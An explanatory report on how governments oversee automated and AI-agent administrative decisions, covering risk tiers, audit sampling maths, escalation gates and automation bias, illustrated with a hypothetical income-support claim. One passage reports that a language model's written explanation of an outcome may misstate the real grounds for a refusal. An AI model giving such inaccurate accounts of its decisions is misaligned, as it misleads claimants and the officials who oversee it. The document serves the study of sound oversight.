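# Human Oversight of Automated Public Decisions: Where Low-Cost Review Fails, and Whether AI Should Only Prepare the Case

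## How public decisions are automated and what oversight is for

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on one person's or one firm's case, such as when a council refuses a building permit, a tax office decides that someone owes money, or an immigration service renews a visa. Large states make millions of these decisions a year. An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes them. Some systems follow fixed rules, others use a statistical model, and the newest use a language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. Human oversight is everything officials do to control the software, including testing it before launch, correcting individual outcomes and reopening old cases.

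Officials rarely have time to examine each case in full, which is often why the public body bought the software. They use quicker checks instead. How many errors those checks catch depends a good deal on which part of the decision the software handles, so it helps to follow one decision from beginning to end.

### One claim, from application to appeal

A shop assistant in an imaginary country loses half her hours in March and claims income support, which goes to people who earn less than 1,400 euros a month. The first step is intake, in which she fills in an online form and the benefits office confirms her identity and checks that nothing is missing. The office then gathers records, including pay data from the tax authority, her tenancy agreement and the bank statements she uploads. These make up the case record, the data and documents the decision will be based on.

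Next, someone has to find the facts. Her form lists March earnings of 900 euros, but the tax data show 1,510 because her employer mistakenly filed February's figure a second time. A caseworker, the official who handles individual cases, might resolve this with a five-minute call to the employer. Only then can the office apply the rules. Part of that is arithmetic, such as checking whether her income is below 1,400 euros, and part may call for judgment, such as deciding whether the friend who stays three nights a week is a "partner" whose wages count.

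The office then decides whether to grant the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. It writes to her with its reasons and carries out the decision by paying her or closing the claim. If she disagrees, she can appeal, typically to another official and then to a tribunal.

Suppose the office accepts the 1,510 without ringing the employer. It then correctly compares that figure with 1,400, sends a clear letter and closes the claim on time, but she gets nothing for a month in which she qualified for support. A reviewer who checks only whether the office applied the threshold properly will find no error.

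### What each kind of software takes over

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what each lets people do, such as inspect the logic or contest an outcome. Three broader groups are enough to follow a claim.

Fixed-rule programs are the oldest kind of automated decision system. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN all work out eligibility for public benefits from rules that programmers wrote into code. The program applies the rules, and the decision, letter and payment can follow automatically. A major advantage is that an expert can trace why a claim failed. Errors in these three systems typically arose because someone had coded a rule incorrectly or because a policy's meaning had changed when it was turned into code. Readable rules can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues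 give the example of a program that declines anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave although the code never mentions sex. A fixed-rule program also takes its facts as given, so if the record contains the figure 1,510, the program uses it even if it is wrong.

A statistical scoring model uses past cases to estimate how likely something is. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded characteristic by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers derive the weights from past child-welfare records, so the weights can reproduce past inequalities. Auditors can read the weights, which makes the tool fairly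 easy to inspect. They can't interpret a neural network's weights in this way, so they have to test how the model behaves.

A score applies no legal rule. In a benefits office, it would most likely be used alongside fact-finding to pick out claims for closer investigation. The shop assistant's two income figures might well raise her score. That could help her if a caseworker rings the employer, or hurt her if the office treats the mismatch as a sign of fraud.

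An AI agent uses a language model to carry out several steps of a task by itself, with access to tools and records. It could read a person's payslip, notice that it conflicts with the tax data, ask the employer for a correction and draft the letter. Agents can therefore take on intake, record-gathering, fact-finding and writing the reasons for a decision, work that fixed-rule programs largely left to people. Estonia's Bürokratt, an early public-sector example, began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are adding a language model that queries the state's databases, and the long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the agents of different government agencies.

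Rystrøm and colleagues describe agentic systems as "still in their infancy" and find that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well these systems do administrative work. They also warn that, at the reasons step, the explanation a language model writes for an outcome may not reflect what produced it. A refusal letter could therefore be fluent and plausible but misstate the grounds for the refusal.

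Public bodies can combine all three. An agent might assemble the record, a fixed-rule calculator might compare the claimant's income with the threshold, and a score might determine which claims a caseworker sees. This is probably a sensible design, since the calculator does arithmetic more predictably than a language model. However, a reviewer who finds a bad refusal then has three places to look for the cause.

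### When officials can check

Before deployment, officials can run the software on old claims with known answers, or assess what harm it might do and to whom. Before a decision takes effect, a caseworker can approve the proposed refusal (sign-off), or the system can pass the claim to a person because the two income figures disagree (escalation). Afterwards, auditors can re-examine a sample of closed claims, and the claimant can appeal.

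Faults come to light at different times. If a programmer enters a threshold as 1,040 instead of 1,400, the mistake affects every claimant between the two figures, and a competent test before launch will expose it at almost no cost. That test won't catch an employer's duplicate filing made after launch. An appeal can correct the resulting error, but perhaps months after the claimant's rent was due.

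The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed how governments oversee their use of AI. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 14 of 36 member countries require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 have internal review committees, 11 audit systems after deployment, and only 8 have channels for citizens' feedback or complaints about AI. Most of these governments can therefore deploy an AI system without assessing its risks first, and most don't audit it afterwards. The figures count countries that have each practice, so they don't show how many systems go through it or how thorough it is.

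Agents make it harder to say when oversight should happen, because they act many times before there is any ruling to approve. They request records, write to employers, and leave out documents that seem irrelevant. When a proposed refusal reaches a caseworker, the agent may have made the choices that matter twenty steps earlier. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to happen while agents run, with people able to monitor, limit and interrupt them.

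### What a check is supposed to achieve

The obvious aim of oversight is to catch errors. People also want it to fit the decision to the person, so that someone notices when a rule gives an absurd result for someone in unusual circumstances. They want reasons that the claimant can understand and dispute, and an official or agency that is answerable for the decision and can't blame the computer. Rystrøm and colleagues use an overlapping list of public values that includes explainability and accountability, and adds non-discrimination and the state's capacity to run its systems competently.

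One check seldom serves all of these purposes. An audit of 2,000 closed claims can give a good estimate of the error rate and help the agency repair its software, but it doesn't help a claimant whose case wasn't sampled. Appeals provide individual attention only to people who file them. Testing before launch makes treatment consistent, but a person with unusual circumstances needs to be treated differently.

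Having a named official sign off every refusal may catch few errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The official can then take the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish named a "moral crumple zone". Sign-off still looks like accountability, and in some places the legal consequences depend on whether a person took the decision. An agency that adds sign-off should be able to tell its staff which of the aims it is meant to serve. If the aim is to catch errors, the agency needs evidence that sign-off catches them.

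### Why nobody reviews everything

Suppose an agency makes *N* decisions a year and officials check a share *s* of them, spending *t* minutes on each check. If each official works *H* hours a year, the agency needs *N* × *s* × *t* / (60 × *H*) officials to do the checking.

Suppose there are a million claims a year, each official works 1,500 hours a year, and a full examination (reading the documents, resolving conflicts and applying the rules afresh) takes 45 minutes. These numbers are invented but plausible.

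| Check | Share of claims | Minutes each | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full examination of every claim | 100% | 45 | 500 |
| Quick sign-off on every claim | 100% | 2 | 22 |
| Full examination of a random sample | 2% | 45 | 10 |

The 500 officials are roughly as many as it would take to decide the claims by hand, since fully examining a claim takes the same work as deciding it. An agency that reviews everything therefore pays for both its old staff and the software. Full review is "unaffordable" here in the sense that it leaves little financial reason to automate, even for a state rich enough to pay for it.

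The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. At 1,600 hours per person-year, that is about 115 million minutes, so one minute of human checking on each of 115 million transactions would use up the entire saving.

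Low-cost review means any check that avoids a full human examination of every case. It includes automatic rule checks, sampling audits, escalation, quick sign-off and reliance on appeals. These checks are low-cost for the agency, but they may shift the burden to other people. Appeals look cheap to a benefits office partly because the claimant has to find the mistake, collect the proof and wait.

Still, the comparison with a careful official who studies every file makes past practice look better than it was. When an office that handles cases by hand has a backlog, people wait for money they need now, and caseworkers hurry too. The pressure on them may grow as citizens begin using software agents to apply for services, which Rystrøm and colleagues warn could greatly increase the number of requests. If *N* doubles, so does every figure in the last column.

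### How far agents had got by late 2026

The OECD survey found that governments in 35 of 36 member countries used AI, 31 of them for internal processes and 27 in public services. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, was less common and was used mostly for lower-risk work. Its most common use, in 20 countries, was to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and search. In 15 countries, it was used to write reports or summaries to inform decisions. The survey leaves out Germany and the United States. Its data come largely from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to the use of AI agents.

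The best recent evidence on agents comes from the interviews behind the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026). *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports that the interviews covered practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, and that none of the organisations gave agents unrestricted autonomy. They tended to use agents where tasks were structured, someone could check the results, and errors were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, then required a person's review or approval. The sample is small and mixes public bodies with AI developers, other businesses and universities, so it can't show how common these practices are in benefits offices. The government work that Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama mention includes sorting correspondence, helping with planning and permits, and determining which legal provisions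 apply to a query, which comes close to applying the rules.

Ukraine has the most visible live service. By October 2025 its government portal, Diia, had an agent that could issue an income certificate in a chat. Fedorov, then the responsible minister, presented it in *Diia.AI* as the first national AI agent to deliver services directly. In May 2026 the agent was added to the mobile app, where people could use it to get residency certificates for adults and children and to pay traffic fines, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry still called it an open beta, but reported that 3 million people used it in its first month on mobile, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). None of these services requires a judgment about eligibility, because a certificate copies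 what a register already holds, and someone else has already imposed the fine when the agent offers a payment link.

Elsewhere, many government AI projects never got past the pilot phase (OECD, 2025). One likely reason is that few governments measure results. In a later OECD survey, only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the effects of their AI systems. In the United States, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation, but this is a trade outlet's broad description and doesn't establish that agents decide the claims. *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* (Levinson, 2026) covers a playbook meant to help state and local leaders prepare for agents, which suggests that many were still getting ready.

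The United Arab Emirates has much bolder plans. It intends to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to autonomous agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The cabinet has since approved a first list of federal services for the change and a programme to train 80,000 employees, the Dubai Media Office announced. But most governments find agentic AI hard to put into practice, according to the foreword of the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026). When it presented the report, the World Economic Forum (2026) advised governments to start with small pilots and deliberately limit what agents may do.

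Ukraine's next step is smaller than the Emirati one but may matter more for income support. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) reported in August that the ministry plans for Diia to use data from state registers to offer people the programmes and payments they are entitled to. The first such service is due by the end of 2026. To tell a shop assistant that she qualifies for a payment, the software has to work out what she earns and compare it with a threshold. If the register holds the wrong figure, she may never hear about the payment, and she will have no refusal to appeal.

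## How low-cost review works: records, risk tiers, samples and escalation

Low-cost review relies on errors clustering in certain kinds of decisions. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a week. Of these, 9,000 renew payments for people whose circumstances haven't changed, and 0.1% of them are wrong. The other 1,000 are first refusals, and 5% of them are wrong. The office therefore makes 9 bad renewals and 50 bad refusals a week. If its staff have time to examine 300 decisions fully and spread those examinations evenly, they will find about two of these errors. If they examine only refusals, they will find about 15.

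*What affordable oversight looks like*, written by Donaldson for the New Zealand consultancy Boost, argues that oversight costs an agency most when it watches every decision equally closely. Donaldson would let an agent renew payments by itself but leave refusals to an official. Unchanged renewals and first refusals are examples of decision classes, groups of decisions with similar stakes that are about equally easy to reverse. As evidence about a class builds up, Donaldson would change how much the agent may do in it.

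The argument is stronger for software than for people because software repeats its mistakes. A reviewer who finds that a tired caseworker misread one payslip learns little about the next file. But a program that mishandles one duplicate pay filing will probably mishandle every duplicate, so a reviewer who finds one such error can search for the others and correct them together.

However, the office in the example already knows where its errors are, which an office can learn only by reviewing some cases that look safe. Donaldson also concedes that no government has published the cost of continuously supervising automated casework, so nobody has yet shown that the full scheme is affordable.

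### A record of every step

Most low-cost checks depend on a log, which the software writes as it works. For the shop assistant's claim, a useful log would contain the time of the query to the tax authority, the figure that came back (1,510 euros), the earnings on her form (900 euros), the versions of the agent and the rules, the authority under which the agent acted, and the refusal it proposed. An auditor could use this log to reconstruct the refusal months later. Without the version numbers, the auditor might test today's software, find nothing wrong and never learn that an older version had proposed the refusal.

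Canada has made much of this compulsory. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, requires officials to document what automated systems decide and keep the data traceable. Under its 2023 text, a department that licenses software from a company must also keep every released version and retain the right to test it. The Secretariat's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to act on them. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Donaldson describes a duty very similar to the one in the draft as now in force.

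The override rate, the share of machine proposals that officials reject or change, is especially easy to measure. If it jumps from 2% to 9% in one class of decisions, someone should find out why. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the proposals may be good or officials may not be checking them.

Donaldson estimates that a log costs close to nothing if the agency builds it in from the start. That is plausible for storage. But if an agent takes 20 steps on each of a million claims a year, it writes 20 million entries, and people can read only a tiny fraction of them.

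### Machine checks of the log

Software can read all 20 million logs. The office writes its requirements as conditions a computer can test (called rules as code when the requirements are legal ones), and a program checks every log against them. Some conditions cover permission, such as whether the agent had authority to open tax records, and others cover the order of events, such as whether it asked for evidence before it proposed a refusal. The program lists the cases that break a condition, and an official looks into them. Nearly all the cost is in writing the conditions and keeping them up to date.

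Writing a good condition takes some care. A program that flags identical pay in consecutive months would catch the duplicate filing by the shop assistant's employer, but it would also flag everyone on a fixed salary. A better condition would flag claims where the form and the tax data differ by more than 10%. If 4% of a million claims meet it, officials have 40,000 discrepancies to resolve. At five minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours, or a little over two full-time staff, compared with the 500 officials needed to examine every claim.

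A machine check finds only the faults that somebody thought to describe. If programmers have put the same misreading of the law into both the agent and the check, the check will pass every wrong decision that results.

### Canada's risk tiers

Before a Canadian department puts an automated decision system into use, it must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk questions ask about such things as the algorithm, the data, the effects on people's rights and income, and whether the department can reverse the decision. The system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these requirements:

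| Level | Score | Typical effects | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may take it | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | Software may take it | None required |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person must take it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | A person must take it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

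According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review by qualified experts starts at Level II, and Level IV requires at least two experts. The 2024 draft kept the distinction between Levels II and III in who makes the final decision, but would have required a senior official's approval even for the lowest levels.

Earning at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points cuts a department's risk score by 15%. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 45%, which is Level II. A department can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision by consulting widely and planning well for privacy and data quality, even though a wrongful refusal remains just as hard to reverse.

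Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets little or no credit, but for risk questions it means that ignorance lowers the score. The weights are also debatable, since questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for impact.

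Departments complete the questionnaire themselves. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may lack the legal and social expertise to judge effects on people's rights, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Peer review partly corrects for this. When Canada's immigration department built a tool to sort work permit applications, data scientists at the foreign ministry reviewed it. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that the reviewers worked from documents supplied by the immigration department and had no significant concerns. But they asked who would audit the tool after launch, and warned that officers might go easier on applicants whose eligibility the tool had already approved.

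Canada's questionnaire scores an automation project as a whole, although Donaldson cites Canada as a working example of autonomy set by decision class. An agent that handles both renewals and refusals gets a single level unless the department splits the work into separate projects.

Some programs fall outside the tiers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only calculates or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It includes software that summarises a client's information for an officer. In the shop assistant's case, the directive would cover the agent that assembled her record, but probably not the program that compared 1,510 with 1,400.

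### One-off approval and continuous supervision

A score describes a system only as it was on the day of scoring, so Canadian departments must repeat the assessment just before launch, on a schedule afterwards, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the scope guide, a new group of clients or an upgrade in analytical capabilities is a significant change, but retraining that leaves those capabilities largely unchanged is not. If a supplier replaces the language model inside an agent, someone has to judge whether the change is significant.

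One-off approval is also the usual pattern in German agencies, according to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), which draws on interviews with six officials from federal, state and municipal bodies. Project teams typically consult data protection, security and accessibility units at particular moments, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data or add a feature. These units don't usually keep supervising a system after they approve it. Some interviewees said that teams scaled back their own projects before showing them to these units.

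Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will overwhelm this arrangement. An agent can produce so many events worth discussing that the burden of communication between units, which they call "already prohibitive", would multiply. They want the departments that use the agents to supervise them continuously, and a central team to coordinate and do some specialist work, such as testing before launch.

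Their argument seems right for agents that change often, but six interviews can't show how well either approach works. All six officials had taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and the practices they described came from ordinary digital projects. The remedy also relies on staff outside the digital units to do the continuous supervising. According to the interviews, these staff already had heavy workloads and tended to see overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden.

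Donaldson suggests that an agency authorise an agent once and then monitor what it does, just as aviation regulators certify an aircraft type once and then watch the data from its flights. The comparison is useful, but benefits offices are less likely to notice failures. Aviation regulators hear about a crash without having to look for it, whereas a person who wrongly loses 400 euros a month may give up without complaining.

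Canada's work permit tool is an example of continuous supervision on a small scale. In response to the peer review, the immigration department committed to drawing a random sample of applications twice a week and having staff assess each one fully by hand. Analysts produce weekly statistics, and irregular data can trigger a targeted review. After three months of good results, the department may switch to fortnightly or monthly reports. This would save money, but a later fault could go unnoticed for longer.

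### What a random sample can find

Suppose the office with 10,000 decisions a week audits a random sample of one case in 200, or 50 cases a week. At 45 minutes per case, the audit takes 37.5 hours, about one person's working week.

Now suppose a defect leads to a wrong decision in 0.2% of cases, or 20 people a week. The chance that all 50 sampled cases are unaffected is 0.998^50, or about 90.5%, so the audit has only a 9.5% chance of including an affected case in any given week. On average, it will take 1/0.095 weeks, or about ten and a half, to include the first one, and by then the defect will have affected about 210 people. There is a 5% chance that the audit will include no affected cases for 30 weeks, during which the defect will affect 600 people.

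This assumes that auditors recognise the mistake in every affected case they examine. If they notice it in only 70%, the average wait rises to nearly 15 weeks and the number of people to almost 300.

A clean sample is also weak evidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 50 cases is (1 − *p*)^50. This is still 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a week with no errors in the sample is compatible with almost 600 wrong decisions that week. By the "rule of three", the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean cases. To show that errors affect fewer than 0.2% of cases, the office would need about 1,500 clean cases in a row. At 50 cases a week, that takes 30 weeks, and the software would have to stay the same during that time.

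A sample's precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the size of the caseload. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reviewed 3,998 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to estimate how much money eligible people were missing out on. The sample covered only 0.07% of claimants, according to the department's *Background information and methodology note* on unfulfilled eligibility. If a problem affects 10% of claims, a simple random sample of that size will usually measure it to within one percentage point. But it would contain only about eight cases of a defect that affects 0.2%, and reviewers might not realise that the eight had a common cause. The department's surveys are meant to measure overall levels. Its *Background information and methodology note* on fraud and error describes the estimates as a way to track how much spending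 is affected by fraud and error over time, and says they don't measure proven fraud.

### Stratified and targeted samples

The office can do better with the same 50 cases by sampling each decision class separately (stratified sampling). A simple random sample would contain about 45 renewals and 5 refusals. Suppose the office instead draws 10 renewals and 40 refusals. The table shows the chance of catching an affected case in a given week, and how many people the defect affects on average before the first catch.

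| Weekly sample of 50 | Defect hits 20 of 1,000 refusals | Defect hits 20 of 9,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 9.5%; about 210 people | 9.5%; about 210 people |
| 40 refusals and 10 renewals | 55%; about 36 people | 2.2%; about 910 people |

Stratifying the sample helps a lot if the office has guessed correctly where the defect is, but four times as many people are harmed if it has guessed wrong. Stratifying may still be sensible when a mistaken renewal is easy to reverse and a mistaken refusal leaves someone without rent money.

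The office also has to weight the results by each group's share of decisions. If auditors find two errors among the 40 refusals and none among the 10 renewals, the raw error rate is 4%. But refusals make up only a tenth of decisions, so the estimated error rate for the whole caseload is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.5%.

Targeted sampling selects individual cases that are likely to be wrong. The US Social Security Administration does this for disability benefits, where state agencies make the initial decisions. By law, it must review at least half of the grants to adults before they take effect. According to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025), the agency uses a statistical model to identify the grants most likely to be wrong and draws its sample from them.

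According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers in the 2024 fiscal year checked about 358,000 decisions before they took effect, at a direct cost of $60 million, or roughly $170 each. They returned 4.1% for correction, and the agency expected 1.6% to change from payment to refusal. Counting appeals, the programme cost $74 million and should save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, about $12 for every $1 spent. People made the original decisions, so the programme isn't a test of automated casework.

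These savings come entirely from not paying benefits. Reviews of refusals are discretionary, and correcting a wrongful refusal costs the government money. A finance ministry that judged reviews by their financial return would therefore fund the American reviews of granted claims and neglect refused claimants, who have the most to lose. The reviewers' corrections are also open to dispute, and the agency expects only about 3,200 of its 5,700 reversals to survive appeal.

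Britain has a bigger programme that reviews existing Universal Credit claims. By March 2025 it had about 6,000 staff and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. That is about £500 per claim reviewed. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25 incorrect, fewer than the ministry expected. Because these reviews are targeted, the 20% can't be used as the error rate for all claims. An agency that relies on targeted reviews still needs a random sample, partly to find out what the targeting misses.

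### Escalation of doubtful cases

Audits usually find a mistake after it has affected someone, while escalation to a person is meant to prevent it. In the simplest version, software can only approve. A Canadian tool for visitor records, which let people extend a stay, approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends all others to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, according to *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. An officer still does the security checks and makes the final decision. The department's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a similar process for some applications from spouses and partners.

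This protects applicants from automatic refusals, but those escalated may have to wait. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca (2023), auditors said the immigration department's quality management complied with the rules. But only applicants who met the tool's criteria got faster processing. The department had hoped to move the freed-up staff to everyone else's files but hadn't yet done so.

Agents need more detailed conditions for escalation, since they can go wrong at any step. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a gate that tests every step. It escalates a situation *s* if at least one of these holds:

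- *N*(*s*) < *τ*: the situation is rare, having occurred fewer than *τ* times in past records.
- *H*(*s*) > *h*₀: past cases went in many different directions from here.
- *w*(*s*) > *w*₀: a lot of money is usually at stake, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*H* is Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the share of past cases that took a particular next step. If the next step was always the same, *H* is 0 bits. With two equally common next steps it is 1 bit, and with four it is 2 bits. *H* therefore measures how predictable past practice was, not a language model's stated confidence.

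The gate's usefulness depends on how the agency describes a situation. If it describes the shop assistant's claim only as "recorded income above threshold", there are thousands of precedents, nearly all refusals, and the sum is small, so the gate lets the refusal through. If the description includes "form and tax data disagree", past caseworkers may have responded in different ways, by ringing the employer, asking for payslips or refusing. The higher entropy could then send her claim to a person. The money test won't help her, because it measures the size of the payment, not how badly she needs it. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that a real deployment would need a measure of risk suited to its own field.

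### What escalation costs

Suppose a case takes *T* steps, of which *K* go to a person. If a step costs *c*_A when the agent takes it and *c*_H when an official does, the total is *c*_A(*T* − *K*) + *c*_H*K*. Rearranging this and taking averages gives Pal and Bhattacharya's cost identity:

cost per case = *c*_A E[*T*] + (*c*_H − *c*_A) E[*K*]

Here E[*T*] is the average number of steps and E[*K*] the average number escalated.

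They tested the gate on a public log from a multinational company's purchasing department, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Their simulated agent chose the step that most often came next in the first 80% of cases. They compared its choices with what happened in the remaining 20%, which averaged about 5.5 steps per case. The simulated agent has little in common with a modern language model, so its accuracy doesn't show what current agents can do. Any choice that differed from the historical one counted as wrong, even if it would have done no harm.

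Suppose that an agent's step costs 10 cents and an official's step, perhaps ten minutes of work, costs 5.10 euros. The strictest setting in the table then costs 0.10 × 5.5 + 5.00 × 3.02 = 15.65 euros.

| Entropy limit | Steps escalated per case | Cost per case | Cases with no wrong step by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | €15.65 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | €11.85 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | €10.05 | 45.2% |

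If officials took every step, a case would cost about 28 euros. Loosening the gate from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 5.60 euros but adds roughly 0.6 wrong steps per case. The looser gate therefore saves money overall only if a wrong step costs less than about 9 euros, and in a benefits office one wrong step can cost a claimant a month's income.

Donaldson takes the paper to mean that oversight costs more as autonomy increases, but the identity implies that escalation costs less, because an agency that gives an agent more freedom pays for fewer human steps. The expected cost of the agent's mistakes rises instead. An agency might respond by spending more on audits, but the identity doesn't include that spending.

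Pal and Bhattacharya's results show that the share of next steps with little historical support rises from 1.65% to 12.5% when the threshold for "little support" changes from fewer than 50 past examples to fewer than 1,000. Both percentages come from the version with 668 situations. In their abstract, however, they attribute the increase to a finer description of each situation, which raises the number of situations from 42 to 668. Donaldson repeats this explanation in *Oversight is a capability that runs, not a gate you pass once*.

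| Description | Situations | Steps with under 50 examples | Under 200 | Under 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | not reported | 0.77% | 3.24% |
| Plus item type and invoice check | 190 | not reported | 1.94% | 6.81% |
| Plus value and whether a person or system acted | 668 | 1.65% | 4.62% | 12.53% |

With the threshold fixed at 1,000, the finer description alone roughly quadruples the share, from 3.24% to 12.53%. Similarly, if a benefits office describes claims in enough detail to separate the shop assistant's from an ordinary refusal, it will have fewer precedents for each kind, and a gate that tests for rarity will escalate more claims. Whether that is worrying depends on the threshold, since 900 past examples may be plenty for a simple step.

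Escalations also add up across a case. In the full log, with an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could finish without one. At 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. An agency using that lower limit could truthfully report that software handles most steps and still need an official for 93% of its cases. The completion rates in the cost table also assume that officials get every escalated step right.

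## Why quick human sign-off misses errors

Suppose the benefits office has a caseworker approve every decision before it takes effect. The proposed refusal of the shop assistant's claim comes up on his screen with her name, a recorded income of 1,510 euros and the limit of 1,400. He has two minutes to review it and another 239 claims to get through that day, so he will probably approve it.

When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, the office can't fix the problem until it knows why he approved it. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, examines assumptions that agencies make about reviewers. For example, agencies assume that reviewers have the authority to reject a machine's output, know when to do so and have the tools for it. Often at least one of these assumptions is false.

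### Five ways to approve a wrong refusal

The caseworker may trust the software too much. He might see 900 euros on the form and assume the software has already dealt with it. This is automation bias, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, although its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

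The official may also be too busy to check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that targets and time pressure can make it rational for an individual official to defer to software. If so, training on automation bias won't help much.

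Third, the screen may leave out the 900 euros. Even a careful, unhurried caseworker would then approve the refusal, because everything he can see supports it.

The reviewer may also notice the conflict but lack the authority to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

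Finally, rejecting the proposal may take more work than approving it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that in Allegheny County, staff who screen calls about child abuse need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case that the risk tool labels a "mandatory screen-in", but not to investigate it. If our caseworker needs two minutes to approve a proposed refusal and twelve to reject it, each rejection puts him five claims further behind.

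### The laws that rely on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

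Green first finds that research doesn't support human oversight policies. People are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants.

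The second finding is that the policies make flawed software look safe. An agency can promote a tool as more accurate than its staff and then, when someone criticises the tool, point to the staff who check it. If something goes wrong, those staff take the blame. Green thinks this would remain a problem even if people were good reviewers, because the managers who chose and configured the software would still escape responsibility. (Green would instead make agencies justify both the software and its oversight in public before they use it.)

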